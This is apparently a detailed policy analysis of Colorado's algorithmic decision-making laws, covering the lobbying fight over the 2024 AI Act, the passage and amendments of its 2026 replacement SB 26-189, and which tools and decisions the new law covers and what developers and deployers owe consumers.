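A week after the signing, industry groups that said they represented thousands of companies in Colorado told Polis in a joint letter that the act would harm "AI startups" and businesses "large and small" (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). In August 2025 a business chamber leader told Colorado Politics (2025) that small businesses could not afford what was coming. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited its own national survey of small businesses when it requested a veto. Such a survey can show how small firms use technology and what they fear from regulation, but the Chamber was campaigning against the bill, and a national sample reveals little about the effects of one state's law.

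This argument was overstated for small *users* of AI, because the 2024 Act exempted deployers with fewer than fifty employees from the most expensive duties. But a small firm that trained a tool on its own data would have lost the exemption.

The argument was stronger for small *developers*, because that exemption did not cover them. A three-person company selling a hiring tool had to give its customers the same documentation as a large one. Weiser proposed exempting start-ups that were at most five years old, had raised no more than $10 million and earned no more than $5 million, a test he borrowed from a state tax credit. Rodriguez's SB 25-318 would have postponed some duties for small systems and small deployers, and raised the number of employees a deployer could have and still be exempt.

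It was not always clear who spoke for small technology companies. The best-known critic from this group was Bryan Leach, chief executive of Ibotta, a Denver company whose app gives shoppers cash back. Paul suggested that "medium tech" might describe such firms better. The Colorado Independent AI Coalition also took a leading part in the August talks, but Paul could not establish who was behind it. Dolven easily found Intuit, Salesforce and Airbnb in the lobbying reports, but nothing that stood out as "little tech".

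### Who answers for a customer's conduct?

A software developer may know little about how customers use its product. A landlord, for example, can set a cutoff too high, ignore the instructions or use a credit score to judge something it was never meant to measure. BSA (2024), a letter the Business Software Alliance sent to a Senate committee chair while the original bill was pending, raised the problem of holding developers responsible for things that only deployers control.

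The 2024 Act already dealt with part of this, because it limited a developer's duty of care to uses the developer had intended and contracted for. SB 25-318 would have gone further. If a developer stated that its system was not designed for consequential decisions, the bill would have barred deployers from using it for them and made deployers liable if they did. By contrast, the August bill made each party potentially liable for the whole.

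Businesses were divided on this point. Companies that used AI, known as deployers, wanted the law to focus on developers. Weiser wanted this too, and the June 2024 letter proposed it. Developers wanted deployers to answer for their own decisions. Easing the law for one group therefore tended to leave the other more exposed, which helps explain why businesses had no common position in August. Paul said that lobbying coalitions usually form on a bill of this kind, but that this time hardly anyone seemed to agree.

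Rodriguez and Titone rejected the argument that developers were being held responsible for other people's actions. A developer chooses what goes into a score, and a flaw in it can affect every landlord who buys it. Titone said the large companies "don't want to be responsible". That fits their resistance to shared liability, but a company can reasonably object to paying an entire judgment when someone else caused most of the harm.

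### Would companies leave Colorado?

Before the 2024 Act took effect, people who wanted it changed predicted that it could harm business in Colorado. TechNet, a technology industry group, warned in 2024 that the state could end up regulating AI while others did not. Its regional director, Ruthie Barko, and other industry representatives feared that entrepreneurs would not start or expand companies there. Leach worried about Colorado's reputation as a good state for business, and Weiser warned of a "competitive disadvantage".

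Figures on the state's technology sector from the same period do not show an exodus. *The big winner of the special session?* (Bzdek, 2025), a newspaper column, cited the Colorado Chamber's count of 47,440 net new technology jobs over five years and reported that Denver-area companies had raised about $1.7 billion in venture capital in the second quarter of 2025, sharply more than in the first. But most of those five years came before the act, and investors may have expected legislators to soften it. Neither figure measures how many companies would have started or grown without the law.

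Leaving Colorado would also have helped businesses less than the warnings implied. The act applied to businesses operating in Colorado and protected Colorado residents, so a software company that moved to Texas would still have been covered if it kept selling tenant scores to landlords in Denver. An employer could have avoided the act more easily, by hiring people in other states.

### Lobbying

Newspapers and politicians often described the August session as a victory for technology lobbyists. An Axios analysis of state records, quoted by Simon, found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill. Dolven counted 127 groups in the records available at the end of August. Bzdek wrote that "the tech industry hired 150 lobbyists", but not all the clients were technology companies. FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic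 Systems* (2025), an early copy of the registrations, also lists a health insurers' association, groups representing cities and counties, and United Airlines. It shows that the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado AFL-CIO had registered in support of the bill.

Such lists can make a campaign look bigger than it was. For the spring bill, FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) lists rural Bent County eight times, because two lobbying firms and six individuals each registered for it. All eight entries are marked "monitoring", so the county had not taken a side. Amazon, Google and the Colorado Apartment Association registered as seeking amendments. The Colorado Technology Association and a group of lawyers who represent employees opposed the bill. Paul, who had covered fights over guns and oil, was struck by the sour mood in August rather than the number of lobbyists.

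Businesses also complained that the sponsors had shut them out in 2024, and Paul thought the complaint was fair. But the lobbying registrations in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) show that lobbyists for Google and Microsoft were seeking amendments by April 19, nine days after the bill was introduced, and Barko said that TechNet had worked with the sponsors throughout. Still, the bill went from introduction to final passage in four weeks, a short time to settle duties for every business that uses AI to make important decisions.

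The amount spent on the campaign is harder to establish. Bzdek cited a record $69.6 million in lobbying spending in Colorado in fiscal year 2023–24, but that covers every subject before the legislature. In May 2026, News From The States reported that Rodriguez, presenting the replacement bill to a Senate committee, had joked that the amount spent on the AI law could have paid for a new wing of the capitol.

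Simon argued that the industry had gained very little from all this, since every duty in the 2024 Act survived the special session. He called the act a law that "refuses to be moved". He was right about what happened in August, but the delay moved the start date past the end of the 2026 regular session, and opponents used that session to replace the act.

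## How did SB 26-189 pass?

SB 26-189 was introduced on May 1, 2026, and the General Assembly passed it on May 12, with only seven members voting against it. Most of the bargaining was over before the bill was introduced. After the special session of August 2025 failed to produce a rewrite, Governor Polis convened a working group, which met in private through the winter and agreed on a draft in March.

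### The AI Policy Working Group

Polis set out the group's task in a letter dated October 13, 2025. The Gazette (2025) reported that he wanted policies that would "mitigate bias, avoid ambiguity, facilitate innovation and economic growth". He told the members to look at laws in other states, including California, and asked them to consider enforcement together with the duties they placed on developers and deployers.

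The group had eighteen members and first met on October 16. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025) describes three blocs: companies that develop AI, companies and agencies that use it, and labor and advocacy groups that had generally wanted tighter rules. MeriTalk's *Revised Colorado AI Framework Wins Governor’s Support* adds that consumers, hospitals and school districts had representatives. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed a similar format with a mediator in August, and its president, Loren Furman, joined the group. Berrick Abramson of the firm Confluence Strategies ran the discussions.

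The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that business and technology groups were often on one side of the negotiations, with civil-rights and labor groups on the other. They met more often once the 2026 session began, and concentrated on liability, appeals and a few definitions. On March 17 Polis announced that they had agreed unanimously. The meetings were private, so it is hard to know who conceded what, but the draft gives some idea.

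The August deal had collapsed over joint and several liability, which could have made a software company pay for a landlord's share of the harm. The March draft divided fault between them by how much each had contributed. If a court set damages at $500,000 and found the software company 30 percent at fault, the company would normally owe $150,000. But it would owe nothing if the landlord had used the tool in a way the company had not intended, marketed or contracted for.

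Companies and schools had warned that appeals under the 2024 Act might force them to assign most of their staff to reviewing decisions. The draft required human review only where "commercially reasonable". Consumer and labor groups kept the notices, the explanations and the right to correct data, but they gave up most of the 2024 Act's preventive duties, including impact assessments. Furman was particularly pleased that the draft created no new right for individuals to sue. Consumer and labor groups lost little on this point compared with the 2024 Act, because only the attorney general could enforce that law too.

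The draft gave businesses ninety days to correct a violation after a warning, according to Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026). The bill gave them sixty, with an exception for knowing or repeated violations and an end date in 2030. Neither Mayer Brown nor The Sum & Substance mentions an exception or end date in the draft, so consumer advocates may have won these in April. The bill also voided contract clauses that would make a landlord pay for a software company's discrimination, or the company pay for the landlord's. The Sum & Substance had reported that the draft left such contracts alone.

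### The Senate hearing

Senators Rodriguez and Coleman introduced the bill on May 1, with Representatives Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon as the lead sponsors in the House. All four are Democrats. BillTrack50 (2026) lists two early co-sponsors, Republican Senator Mark Baisley and Representative Titone, who had taken her name off the previous year's bill to protest the delay.

The Senate's business, labor and technology committee heard testimony the following Tuesday, May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists twelve witnesses in support, ten who wanted amendments, one who was neutral (Abramson), and none opposed. The Colorado Technology Association, which had sent four people to oppose Rodriguez's bill in spring 2025, sent two to support this one.

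The other supporters included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, the state's largest teachers' union, an association of school executives and the Colorado Hospital Association. Hospitals and schools had particular reasons to be satisfied, because the bill exempted most health-care decisions and let schools meet many of its requirements through their existing student-records procedures.

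Those who wanted amendments came from both sides of the old dispute:

- **Business:** the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Data Industry Association (which represents credit-reporting and screening companies) and the American Innovators Network, a group that speaks for start-ups.
- **Labor, consumers and researchers:** a local of the Communications Workers of America, the Boulder Area Labor Council, Consumer Reports, the workers' legal group Towards Justice, the Women's Foundation of Colorado and the Data & Society Research Institute.

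The tenth was Jed Brown, who spoke for himself. The committee's summary lists each witness's position but not the changes they wanted. A union and a trade association for screening companies probably wanted opposite things. Furman was among the ten, although she had joined the unanimous agreement in March, so evidently not every member was happy with the final wording. She had predicted "additional changes" when Polis announced the agreement.

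The committee adopted two amendments and approved the bill 5–0, less than 90 minutes after the sponsors began presenting it.

### The votes

The official record, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that the House passed the bill on Saturday, May 9, though some accounts give the date as May 12. On May 12 the Senate accepted the House's one amendment and passed the bill again.

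| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Introduction in the Senate | – |
| May 5 | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee | 5–0 |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| May 7 | Senate passage | 34–1 |
| May 8 | House Judiciary Committee | 11–0 |
| May 8 | House Appropriations Committee | 10–1 |
| May 9 | House passage | 57–6 |
| May 12 | Senate passage with the House amendment | 34–1 |
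| May 14 | Governor's signature | – |

The record does not break the votes down by party, but at least eleven Republican senators and fourteen Republican representatives must have voted yes, because Democrats held only 23 of the 35 Senate seats and 43 of the 65 House seats. The signed act names 45 of the state's 100 legislators as sponsors. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists Titone among the House members who voted for it.

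The sponsors presented the bill as balanced. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Coleman called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" and said it would show people how others make important decisions about them. Bacon went further in Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describing guardrails "to prevent discrimination", although the bill had dropped the duty to prevent it. Explanations of decisions may still discourage some discrimination if they help people notice it and complain.

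### What the amendments changed

Legislators adopted six amendments. None changed what a landlord or employer has to tell people, who is entitled to a human review, or how long a business has to correct a violation. The signed act matches the bill Rodriguez introduced on these points, so the ten witnesses who asked for changes got little or nothing on the main duties.

The most important change was to the start date. The version the Colorado General Assembly published on May 1 set a start date of January 1, 2027, for developers' documentation but none for deployers. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) concluded in its first version, dated May 4, that the bill would take effect as soon as Polis signed it. On that reading, a landlord would have owed applicants notices and explanations from mid-May, more than seven months before the attorney general's deadline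 for finishing the rules on them.

The Senate committee addressed this in its two amendments, L.001 and L.002. Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *SB26-189 JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) describes them as technical changes that also clarified the enforcement date. Under the Colorado General Assembly's amended text, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, except for a few provisions, mainly on rule-making, that take effect immediately.

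The bill as introduced would have replaced the 2024 Act on the day Polis signed it, well before the old law's start date of June 30. Moving the whole bill to January had the awkward side effect of delaying the repeal too, so the 2024 Act remained law.

Amendment J.001, from the Senate Appropriations Committee, added money for the Department of Law. This renumbered the bill's later sections, but the list of sections that would take effect immediately was not updated. Read literally, the bill made the money available only on January 1, 2027, the day the rules were due. The House Judiciary Committee corrected this with amendment L.006, which also replaced a vague reference to "the effective date of this act" with January 1, 2027, in the clause on which decisions the law covers. Because of the amendment, the bill had to go back to the Senate on May 12.

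Another apparent slip survived in the final text from the Colorado General Assembly, which puts section 6-1-1706(6), on adding parties to a lawsuit, into effect immediately. The preceding paragraph, 6-1-1706(5), gives the attorney general a general power to write rules, including rules on the meaning of "materially influence". Read literally, that power does not start until January 1, 2027. Separate instructions for him to write rules on explanations, corrections and human review did take effect immediately.

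The Senate also changed "other law" to "existing law" in several provisions on liability. Budget staff treated the Senate's amendments as technical, except those on the start date and funding. But a developer might argue that the new wording protects it from claims under any discrimination law Colorado passes later. A smaller change clarified that an insurer keeps its exemption even if an affiliated company falls outside the state's rules on insurance algorithms.

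### Why it moved so quickly

The session was due to end on May 13, and the 2024 Act was due to take effect on June 30. If the bill had failed, Polis would have had to call another special session or let the old law take effect. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote in *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* that time was short, but that the proposal had a strong chance because the groups whose disagreements had caused earlier bills to fail now supported it. In March, KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reported that legislators still had to turn the recommendations into a bill. They took more than six weeks to introduce one.

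By then xAI had sued, and on April 27, four days before SB 26-189 was introduced, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to begin enforcing the 2024 Act, or any law amending it, until he had finished his rules and the court had ruled in the case. The order removed the immediate threat of penalties, so businesses had less to fear from June 30. But it also left supporters of the 2024 Act with little to gain by blocking the replacement, since the state could not have enforced the old law that summer.

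Critics of the 2024 Act also gained a new example in February, when Palantir, a large data-analysis company, announced that it was moving its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The Sum & Substance reported that some people blamed the law, but its article gives no explanation from Palantir, so this is weak evidence that the law caused the move. The move may still have added to the political pressure.

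Businesses had complained that the legislature passed the 2024 Act too fast, in about four weeks. It passed the replacement in less than half that time, although lawyers and lobbyists had been able to read the working group's draft since March. People outside the negotiations may have had only four days before the Senate hearing to study the bill's changes to that draft.

### $46,190 and no new investigators

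The act gives the Department of Law $46,190 for the budget year from July 2026 to June 2027, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. Legislative staff first estimated $100,403 and 0.8 of a post, but the department then lowered its workload forecast. Employee insurance and other shared costs, which the state budgets separately, bring the total to $56,286.

The money is for writing the rules. Four-tenths of a full-time post for a year is about 21 weeks of one lawyer's time, which is most of the six months between the start of the budget year and the deadline for the rules. The revised *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) from Colorado Legislative Council Staff forecasts no additional spending for the following year, the first full budget year in which the law applies.

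The note assumes that the department will handle complaints under the ADMT Act with its existing staff, alongside other complaints about deceptive business practices, and investigate as resources allow. It also assumes that developers and deployers will obey the law, so the courts will see few new cases. If many landlords ignore the law, the attorney general will have to take lawyers off other consumer cases or ask the legislature for more money.

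The analysts also assumed that state agencies, which must follow the law when they use such tools to decide on public benefits, could begin to comply using their existing funding. They had made a similar assumption in 2024, when they expected that the original act would not apply to any existing state computer system. But software companies then added generative AI to many ordinary products, and the state's technology office had to start cataloguing its systems and assessing their risks.

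## Which systems and decisions does the new law cover?

The ADMT Act applies to "covered ADMT", a term that section 6-1-1701 builds out of several others. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls them "nesting-doll definitions". They come down to four questions:

1. Does the tool process personal data and compute an output that someone uses in a decision about a person?
2. Is the decision in one of seven areas of life?
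3. Does the output materially influence the decision?
4. Does an exclusion apply?

The act covers a tool if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. The answers depend on what a business does with the tool. A landlord who refuses applicants because of a tenant score is using a covered ADMT, while a researcher who only studies the same scores is not.

### Personal data and a computed output

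Most decision software passes the first test. The Colorado General Assembly defined ADMT as technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to generate predictions, rankings, scores or other information that somebody uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so a points formula written in 1995 meets it just as a neural network does. Businesses therefore no longer have to distinguish AI from ordinary software, a need that was one of Weiser's complaints about the 2024 Act.

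"Personal data" has the same meaning as in the Colorado Privacy Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026), submitted as comments to the attorney general, describes it as information that someone can reasonably link to an identifiable person. The definition excludes de-identified data and publicly available information. The public information exception could matter in tenant screening, because eviction cases are often public court records. A screening tool that used only public information might fall outside the act, but most also use private data such as income and credit history.

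The act protects some people who live outside Colorado. It applies to anyone when a business operating in Colorado decides whether they get access to an opportunity there, so someone in Texas who applies for an apartment in Denver has the same rights as a local applicant.

### The seven areas

The act calls these areas "covered domains":

- education enrollment or an education opportunity;
- employment, if the job creates or may create an employer-employee relationship;
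- the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado;
- financial or lending services;
- insurance, including pricing and claims;
- health care;
- essential government services and public benefits.

The housing item covers only residential property, so a baker who wants to rent a shop gets no rights under it. The act does not define financial or lending services. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would limit them to credit and loans, money transfers and exchange, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing, and installment plans. The draft's list does not mention investment advice.

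Within an area, a decision is consequential if it "relates to" providing the service or to a person's access, eligibility, selection or pay. A stricter test applies to prices and other terms, which must be reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access, or otherwise fundamentally alter it. The two tests can give different answers for the same decision. An extra $50 on a deposit would keep few renters out, so it probably fails the stricter test, but setting a deposit also plainly "relates to" providing a lease. A court would probably apply the stricter test, since it would otherwise have little purpose. The choice of test mainly affects whether a business must give notice in advance. A renter who pays slightly more would get no explanation afterwards in either case, because the definition of an adverse outcome has a similarly strict test for prices.

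### What "materially influence" means

Most disputes about coverage will probably concern the third question. An output materially influences a decision only if it is a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision *and* affects the outcome. *De minimis* means too small to matter. Under the act, incidental, trivial or clerical uses do not count.

The law does not specify how much weight is more than de minimis, or trivial. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions for comment. Under the broader one, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. Under the narrower one, a factor is de minimis unless it is a "substantial factor", and a business can point to other information that played a significantly larger role. If a landlord decides mostly on income and rental history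 and a vendor's score counts for about a tenth, the score would probably be more than de minimis under the broader definition but not under the narrower one.

The October draft adopts the narrower definition, according to Crenshaw, who supports the choice. The broader definition seems closer to the statute, because a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. If the final version keeps the narrower definition, fewer rejected applicants will be entitled to an explanation.

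Business groups also disagree with the statute's treatment of human judgment. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, pointed out in its *Letter to Colorado AG on ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that the statute doesn't define "non-de minimis" and asked for a standard based on meaningful human involvement. CCIA, a technology trade group, proposed in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act when a human keeps full authority over the decision. But the statute covers tools that merely "assist" a decision, so a landlord is not exempt just because she makes the final choice herself. California, by contrast, covers only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making.

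The output must also affect the outcome. The statute's examples of this include ranking, scoring and "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made", and the last phrase refers to the process as well as the result. Asking whether the decision would have been different without the output may therefore not be enough. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, proposed a version of that question as one indicator.

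Suppose fifty people apply for an apartment, and the landlord reads their files in the order a program ranks them. She likes the fifth applicant and stops there, so she never opens the thirtieth file. The thirtieth applicant might have lost anyway, so it is hard to show that the ranking changed that applicant's result, but it did change how the landlord chose. The statute's examples favor counting this as influence, although a business could reply that examples cannot remove the basic requirement of an effect on the outcome.

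Even where everyone agrees on the meaning, the facts may be hard to prove. A manager who saw a low score and rejected the applicant can say she would have done so based on income alone, and often only she will know whether this is true. The draft rules would presume influence in many such cases. Crenshaw says this presumption "conflates correlation with causation" because a careful reviewer may simply agree with the tool.

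A deployer must give notice before it uses a covered tool, when it cannot yet know whether the output will affect a particular decision. A landlord who uses scores at all is therefore safest posting the notice for everyone and deciding later which rejected applicants are owed an explanation.

### Exclusions for software, summaries and chatbots

The act has two lists of exclusions, one for technologies that are not ADMT and one for decisions and activities that are not consequential decisions.

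The list of technologies begins with fourteen kinds of ordinary software, including antivirus programs, calculators, databases, spell-checkers and web hosting. Unlike the 2024 Act's similar list, this one has no exception for a technology that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Spreadsheets qualify only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models. Calling a screening product a database should not be enough to exempt it if it also scores the people in its records, because scoring goes beyond what a database does.

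The act also excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. (The text reads "human review of administrative processing", where "of" may be a slip for "or".) The list of decisions has a matching exclusion, which applies only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or other inference that materially influences the result. An employer could use software to translate application letters without falling under the act, but would be covered if the software also marked the most promising ones for interview.

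The law has a separate exclusion for general chatbots that meet two conditions. Nobody may have contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and it must have an acceptable use policy that forbids using its output in such decisions. A chatbot would not qualify if its company forbids tenant screening in the terms of service but advertises it to landlords for that purpose.

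### Advertising, fraud prevention and routine work

Under the ADMT Act, advertising, marketing, search, content moderation and "differentiated product recommendations" are not consequential decisions, whatever their effect. If a system shows an apartment advertisement mainly to younger people, older renters may never learn that it is available, and the Act gives them no right to notice or an explanation. Discrimination laws might still apply.

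The act also excludes cybersecurity, system reliability, controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and compliance with economic sanctions. Facial recognition for sanctions compliance is excluded only if its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity.

The exclusion for fraud prevention could be wide. It covers activities that use fraud-prevention technology, with examples that begin with identity checks and end with reporting controls "required under state or federal law". That last phrase could limit only reporting controls or the whole exclusion. The first reading is more natural. Under it, a landlord's software that rates how likely an applicant's pay stubs are to be fake is probably exempt, so an honest applicant whose pay stub looks unusual would get no explanation under the act. Under the second reading, the software is exempt only where some law requires it.

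Several other exclusions narrow the law only slightly. The act exempts "low-stakes or routine" business processes, such as scheduling and customer-service triage, and routine academic administration, but only if they do not materially influence the kinds of decisions the act covers. A tool that meets this condition would usually fall outside the law anyway because it fails the third test.

### Insurers, health-care bodies and medical devices

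Section 6-1-1708 makes separate arrangements for three sectors that already have their own regulators.

Colorado restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models under a separate insurance statute. The ADMT Act treats insurers and affiliates subject to that statute as complying with the act "in the practice of insurance". Many people whose premiums depend on an algorithm will get no new rights from the act, even though insurance is one of the seven areas. The state insurance commissioner may write rules on what insurers must tell them. An insurer that does not qualify for the carve-out must give the explanations required after an adverse outcome, but the act does not make clear whether it owes the other duties too. The carve-out does not cover an insurer's decisions about its own employees and job applicants.

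*Health-care bodies* covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from the act's ordinary duties except in employment decisions. HIPAA covers most health-care providers and health plans, as well as "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must also operate from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company that treats Coloradans entirely from another state is not exempt.

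A hospital in Denver still has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, including any covered ADMT. It can put this notice in the paperwork on patients' rights. If it uses a covered tool to decide who qualifies for discounted care or other financial assistance, it must also:

- describe the decision and the tool's role;
- list the types of information it relied on;
- explain how to request a correction;
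- explain how to request human review or reconsideration, where applicable.

The hospital can provide all of this in a general disclosure beforehand, so a patient it turns down may never get a letter about her own case. Enforcement is also uncertain, because the carve-out exempts the hospital from section 6-1-1706, which contains the attorney general's enforcement powers under the act. The attorney general might instead rely on a separate clause that makes any violation of part 17 a deceptive trade practice.

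The law's ordinary duties also don't apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees, or to FDA-supervised research and development by drug and device manufacturers. The law requires no substitute notice for devices, but a Colorado clinic that uses FDA-regulated software to read a scan will normally owe the general notice because of its own status under HIPAA.

None of the three carve-outs gives immunity from discrimination claims. Section 6-1-1707, which covers liability for discrimination, still applies under the carve-outs for HIPAA entities and FDA devices. An insurer that is deemed compliant cannot use that status as a defense if it violates other laws.

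Outside these sectors, the act covers organizations of any size, regardless of their revenue or the number of people affected. Zweifel-Keegan notes that it also applies to nonprofits.

### Four tools put through the tests

Each of the four tools in the table processes personal data and is used in one of the seven areas. They differ in what they produce and whether an exclusion applies.

| Tool | Output and area | Material influence? | Exclusion? | Covered? |
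|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's loan-scoring model | Score; lending | Yes, if it helps determine approval | No | Yes |
| Landlord's plain spreadsheet | Rent-to-income ratios; housing | Possibly | Yes, for spreadsheets | No |
| AI summarizer of food-assistance applications | Summary; public benefits | Possibly | Yes, if it only summarizes | Usually not |
| General chatbot asked to rank tenants | Ranking; housing | Yes, if the landlord relies on it | Probably not | Probably |

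The loan-scoring model is the easiest case. If the bank rejects everyone who scores below 620, the score determines the outcome. If a loan officer reads each file and treats the score as one factor among several, the bank could argue that the score's role was de minimis, but it would need to show what else the officer relied on. A separate program that blocks suspected identity thieves before the model scores them would probably fall under the fraud exclusion.

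The spreadsheet is exempt while the landlord reads the ratios and decides for herself. If she adds a formula that marks every applicant below a certain income "reject" and sends refusals without looking further, the spreadsheet no longer requires human analysis, so it loses the exemption and may become a covered ADMT. Crenshaw has asked the attorney general to confirm that tools applying fixed "if-then" cutoffs fall outside the act because they exercise no discretion. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because the definition of ADMT requires only computation, and legislators would have had little need for a limited spreadsheet exemption if every fixed formula were already exempt. Turning on an AI assistant inside the spreadsheet could also end the exemption, even if the landlord still checks every row.

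Whether a summarizer is exempt can depend on a few words in its summary. A caseworker might use one to reduce a forty-page benefits application to one page. If that page also says "likely ineligible", the tool has made a prediction, and it loses its exclusion if the prediction influences the decision. A remark that the applicant "gives an inconsistent account of her income" is harder to classify. The Department of Law's August notice proposed counting any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, which would include this remark. But if the summary only omits a medical expense that would have made her eligible, it contains no score or inference. The tool is then probably exempt, and she would be owed no explanation of its role, even though she may be denied the benefit because of the omission.

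The *chatbot* case depends on the phrase "intended by a person". A landlord pastes in ten applications and asks for a ranking, although the chatbot's use policy forbids this. She is a person and plainly intended to use the ranking to choose a tenant, which favors covering the chatbot. She could argue that the exclusion depends on what the chatbot company intended, but that reading would let her avoid the act by breaking the chatbot's terms of service, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. If the chatbot is covered, she is its deployer and must explain its role to the applicants she rejects. She may get little help from the company that made it, because a developer must provide documentation only for uses that it marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the tool for.

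## What must developers and deployers do, and what can consumers demand?

The ADMT Act sets out its main duties in four sections. Section 6-1-1702 covers what developers must give deployers, 6-1-1703 and 6-1-1704 cover deployers' records and notices, and 6-1-1705 covers what people can ask for after a decision goes against them. A landlord's explanation to a rejected applicant, for example, depends on what the screening company has told the landlord, so anything the company leaves out will probably be missing from the explanation.

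*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, compares this arrangement to the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA). Under that act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening company's report must tell the applicant so, and the applicant can dispute errors with the company. Colorado's law also covers tools that a business runs on data it collected itself, and adds the possibility of human review.

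### What developers owe deployers

A developer must make documentation available to every deployer of its tool, in a form the deployer can reasonably understand. The Colorado General Assembly listed five things it must contain:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data, including personal data, that went into training it, as far as the developer knows them;
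- known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the tool;
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and, where applicable, having a human review its output;
- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs for its own disclosures to consumers.

A company that sells tenant scores might write that landlords may use the score to choose tenants but not to set deposits, that it trained the model on credit files and past leases, and that the score is unreliable for people with little credit history. If it has never checked how the score treats people who pay with housing vouchers, it has nothing to report about that, and section 6-1-1702 does not require it to check. Goodwin expects that the risk of discrimination claims may lead developers to test their tools anyway.

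The developer may hold back trade secrets and legally protected information, but it must tell the deployer when it withholds something the deployer needs for its disclosures.

Developers must also tell deployers, within a reasonable time, about *material updates*. These are changes that a developer knows or should know are likely to affect the tool's intended use, or its outputs in a way that matters for that use. If the screening company starts giving medical debt twice as much weight, it must tell the landlords who use its tool. It doesn't have to tell them about a new logo, or about a bug fix that doesn't materially change the scores. The developer can put the details in public release notes if it directly notifies each deployer that they have been published.

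These duties begin when a developer creates a tool for use in consequential decisions, or learns that a customer is using the tool for them in a way that fits its intended and contracted uses. Suppose a company licenses a payment-risk score for "screening customers and applicants" and then learns that a landlord is using it to choose tenants. The company probably owes the landlord documentation from then on. If the contract had limited the score to collecting overdue bills, the company would owe nothing, even if it knew about the landlord.

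The definition of a developer also covers companies that make components for such tools, such as a module that matches applicants to eviction records, unless they do not actually know that someone has built their product into a covered tool. A landlord that writes its own scoring program and keeps it in-house is not a developer, so it does not have to produce documentation, but it has all the duties of a deployer. An unrelated business that changes a tool's intended use can replace the original maker as the developer.

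Developers must keep records, including version numbers, change logs and notices of updates, for at least three years after creating them. Deployers must keep theirs for at least three years after each decision. If a landlord rejects an applicant in December 2029 using a version of a scoring tool from January 2027, the landlord must keep its records until December 2032, but the developer could discard that version's change log in January 2030.

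### Notice before the decision

Before using a covered tool, a deployer must give clear and conspicuous notice that includes instructions for getting more information. A public posting is enough only if it is prominent and people can reasonably find it where they deal with the business. For example, a landlord could put a link beside the button that submits a rental application, but a sentence deep in a privacy policy would probably not qualify.

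The notice does not have to name the tool or describe what it measures. A renter has no right under the ADMT Act to a decision made without the tool, but she may have one under the Colorado Privacy Act. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a business must honor a request to opt out of profiling if the decision is fully automated or a human only reviews the output. The business can refuse if a human is more closely involved and it gives the renter certain information about the decision.

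The new law does not settle how these opt-out rules fit with its own notices and reviews. In July, Future of Privacy Forum (2026) warned that if only one of the two laws covers a decision, the person affected could be left without an explanation, an opt-out or an appeal. The Privacy Act generally applies only to businesses that handle data on large numbers of people, so someone applying to rent from a small landlord may get an explanation but have no way to opt out.

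### The disclosure after a refusal

A deployer must give a fuller disclosure after an adverse outcome. An adverse outcome is a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces an opportunity or service. It can also be a decision that sets materially worse terms than similar people receive, if those terms are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. A renter charged a large deposit seldom knows what the landlord asked of other tenants, so in practice the landlord decides whether those terms require a disclosure.

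Within thirty days after making the decision, the deployer must provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it;
- instructions and a simple process for requesting the tool's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights to correction and human review, and how to use them.

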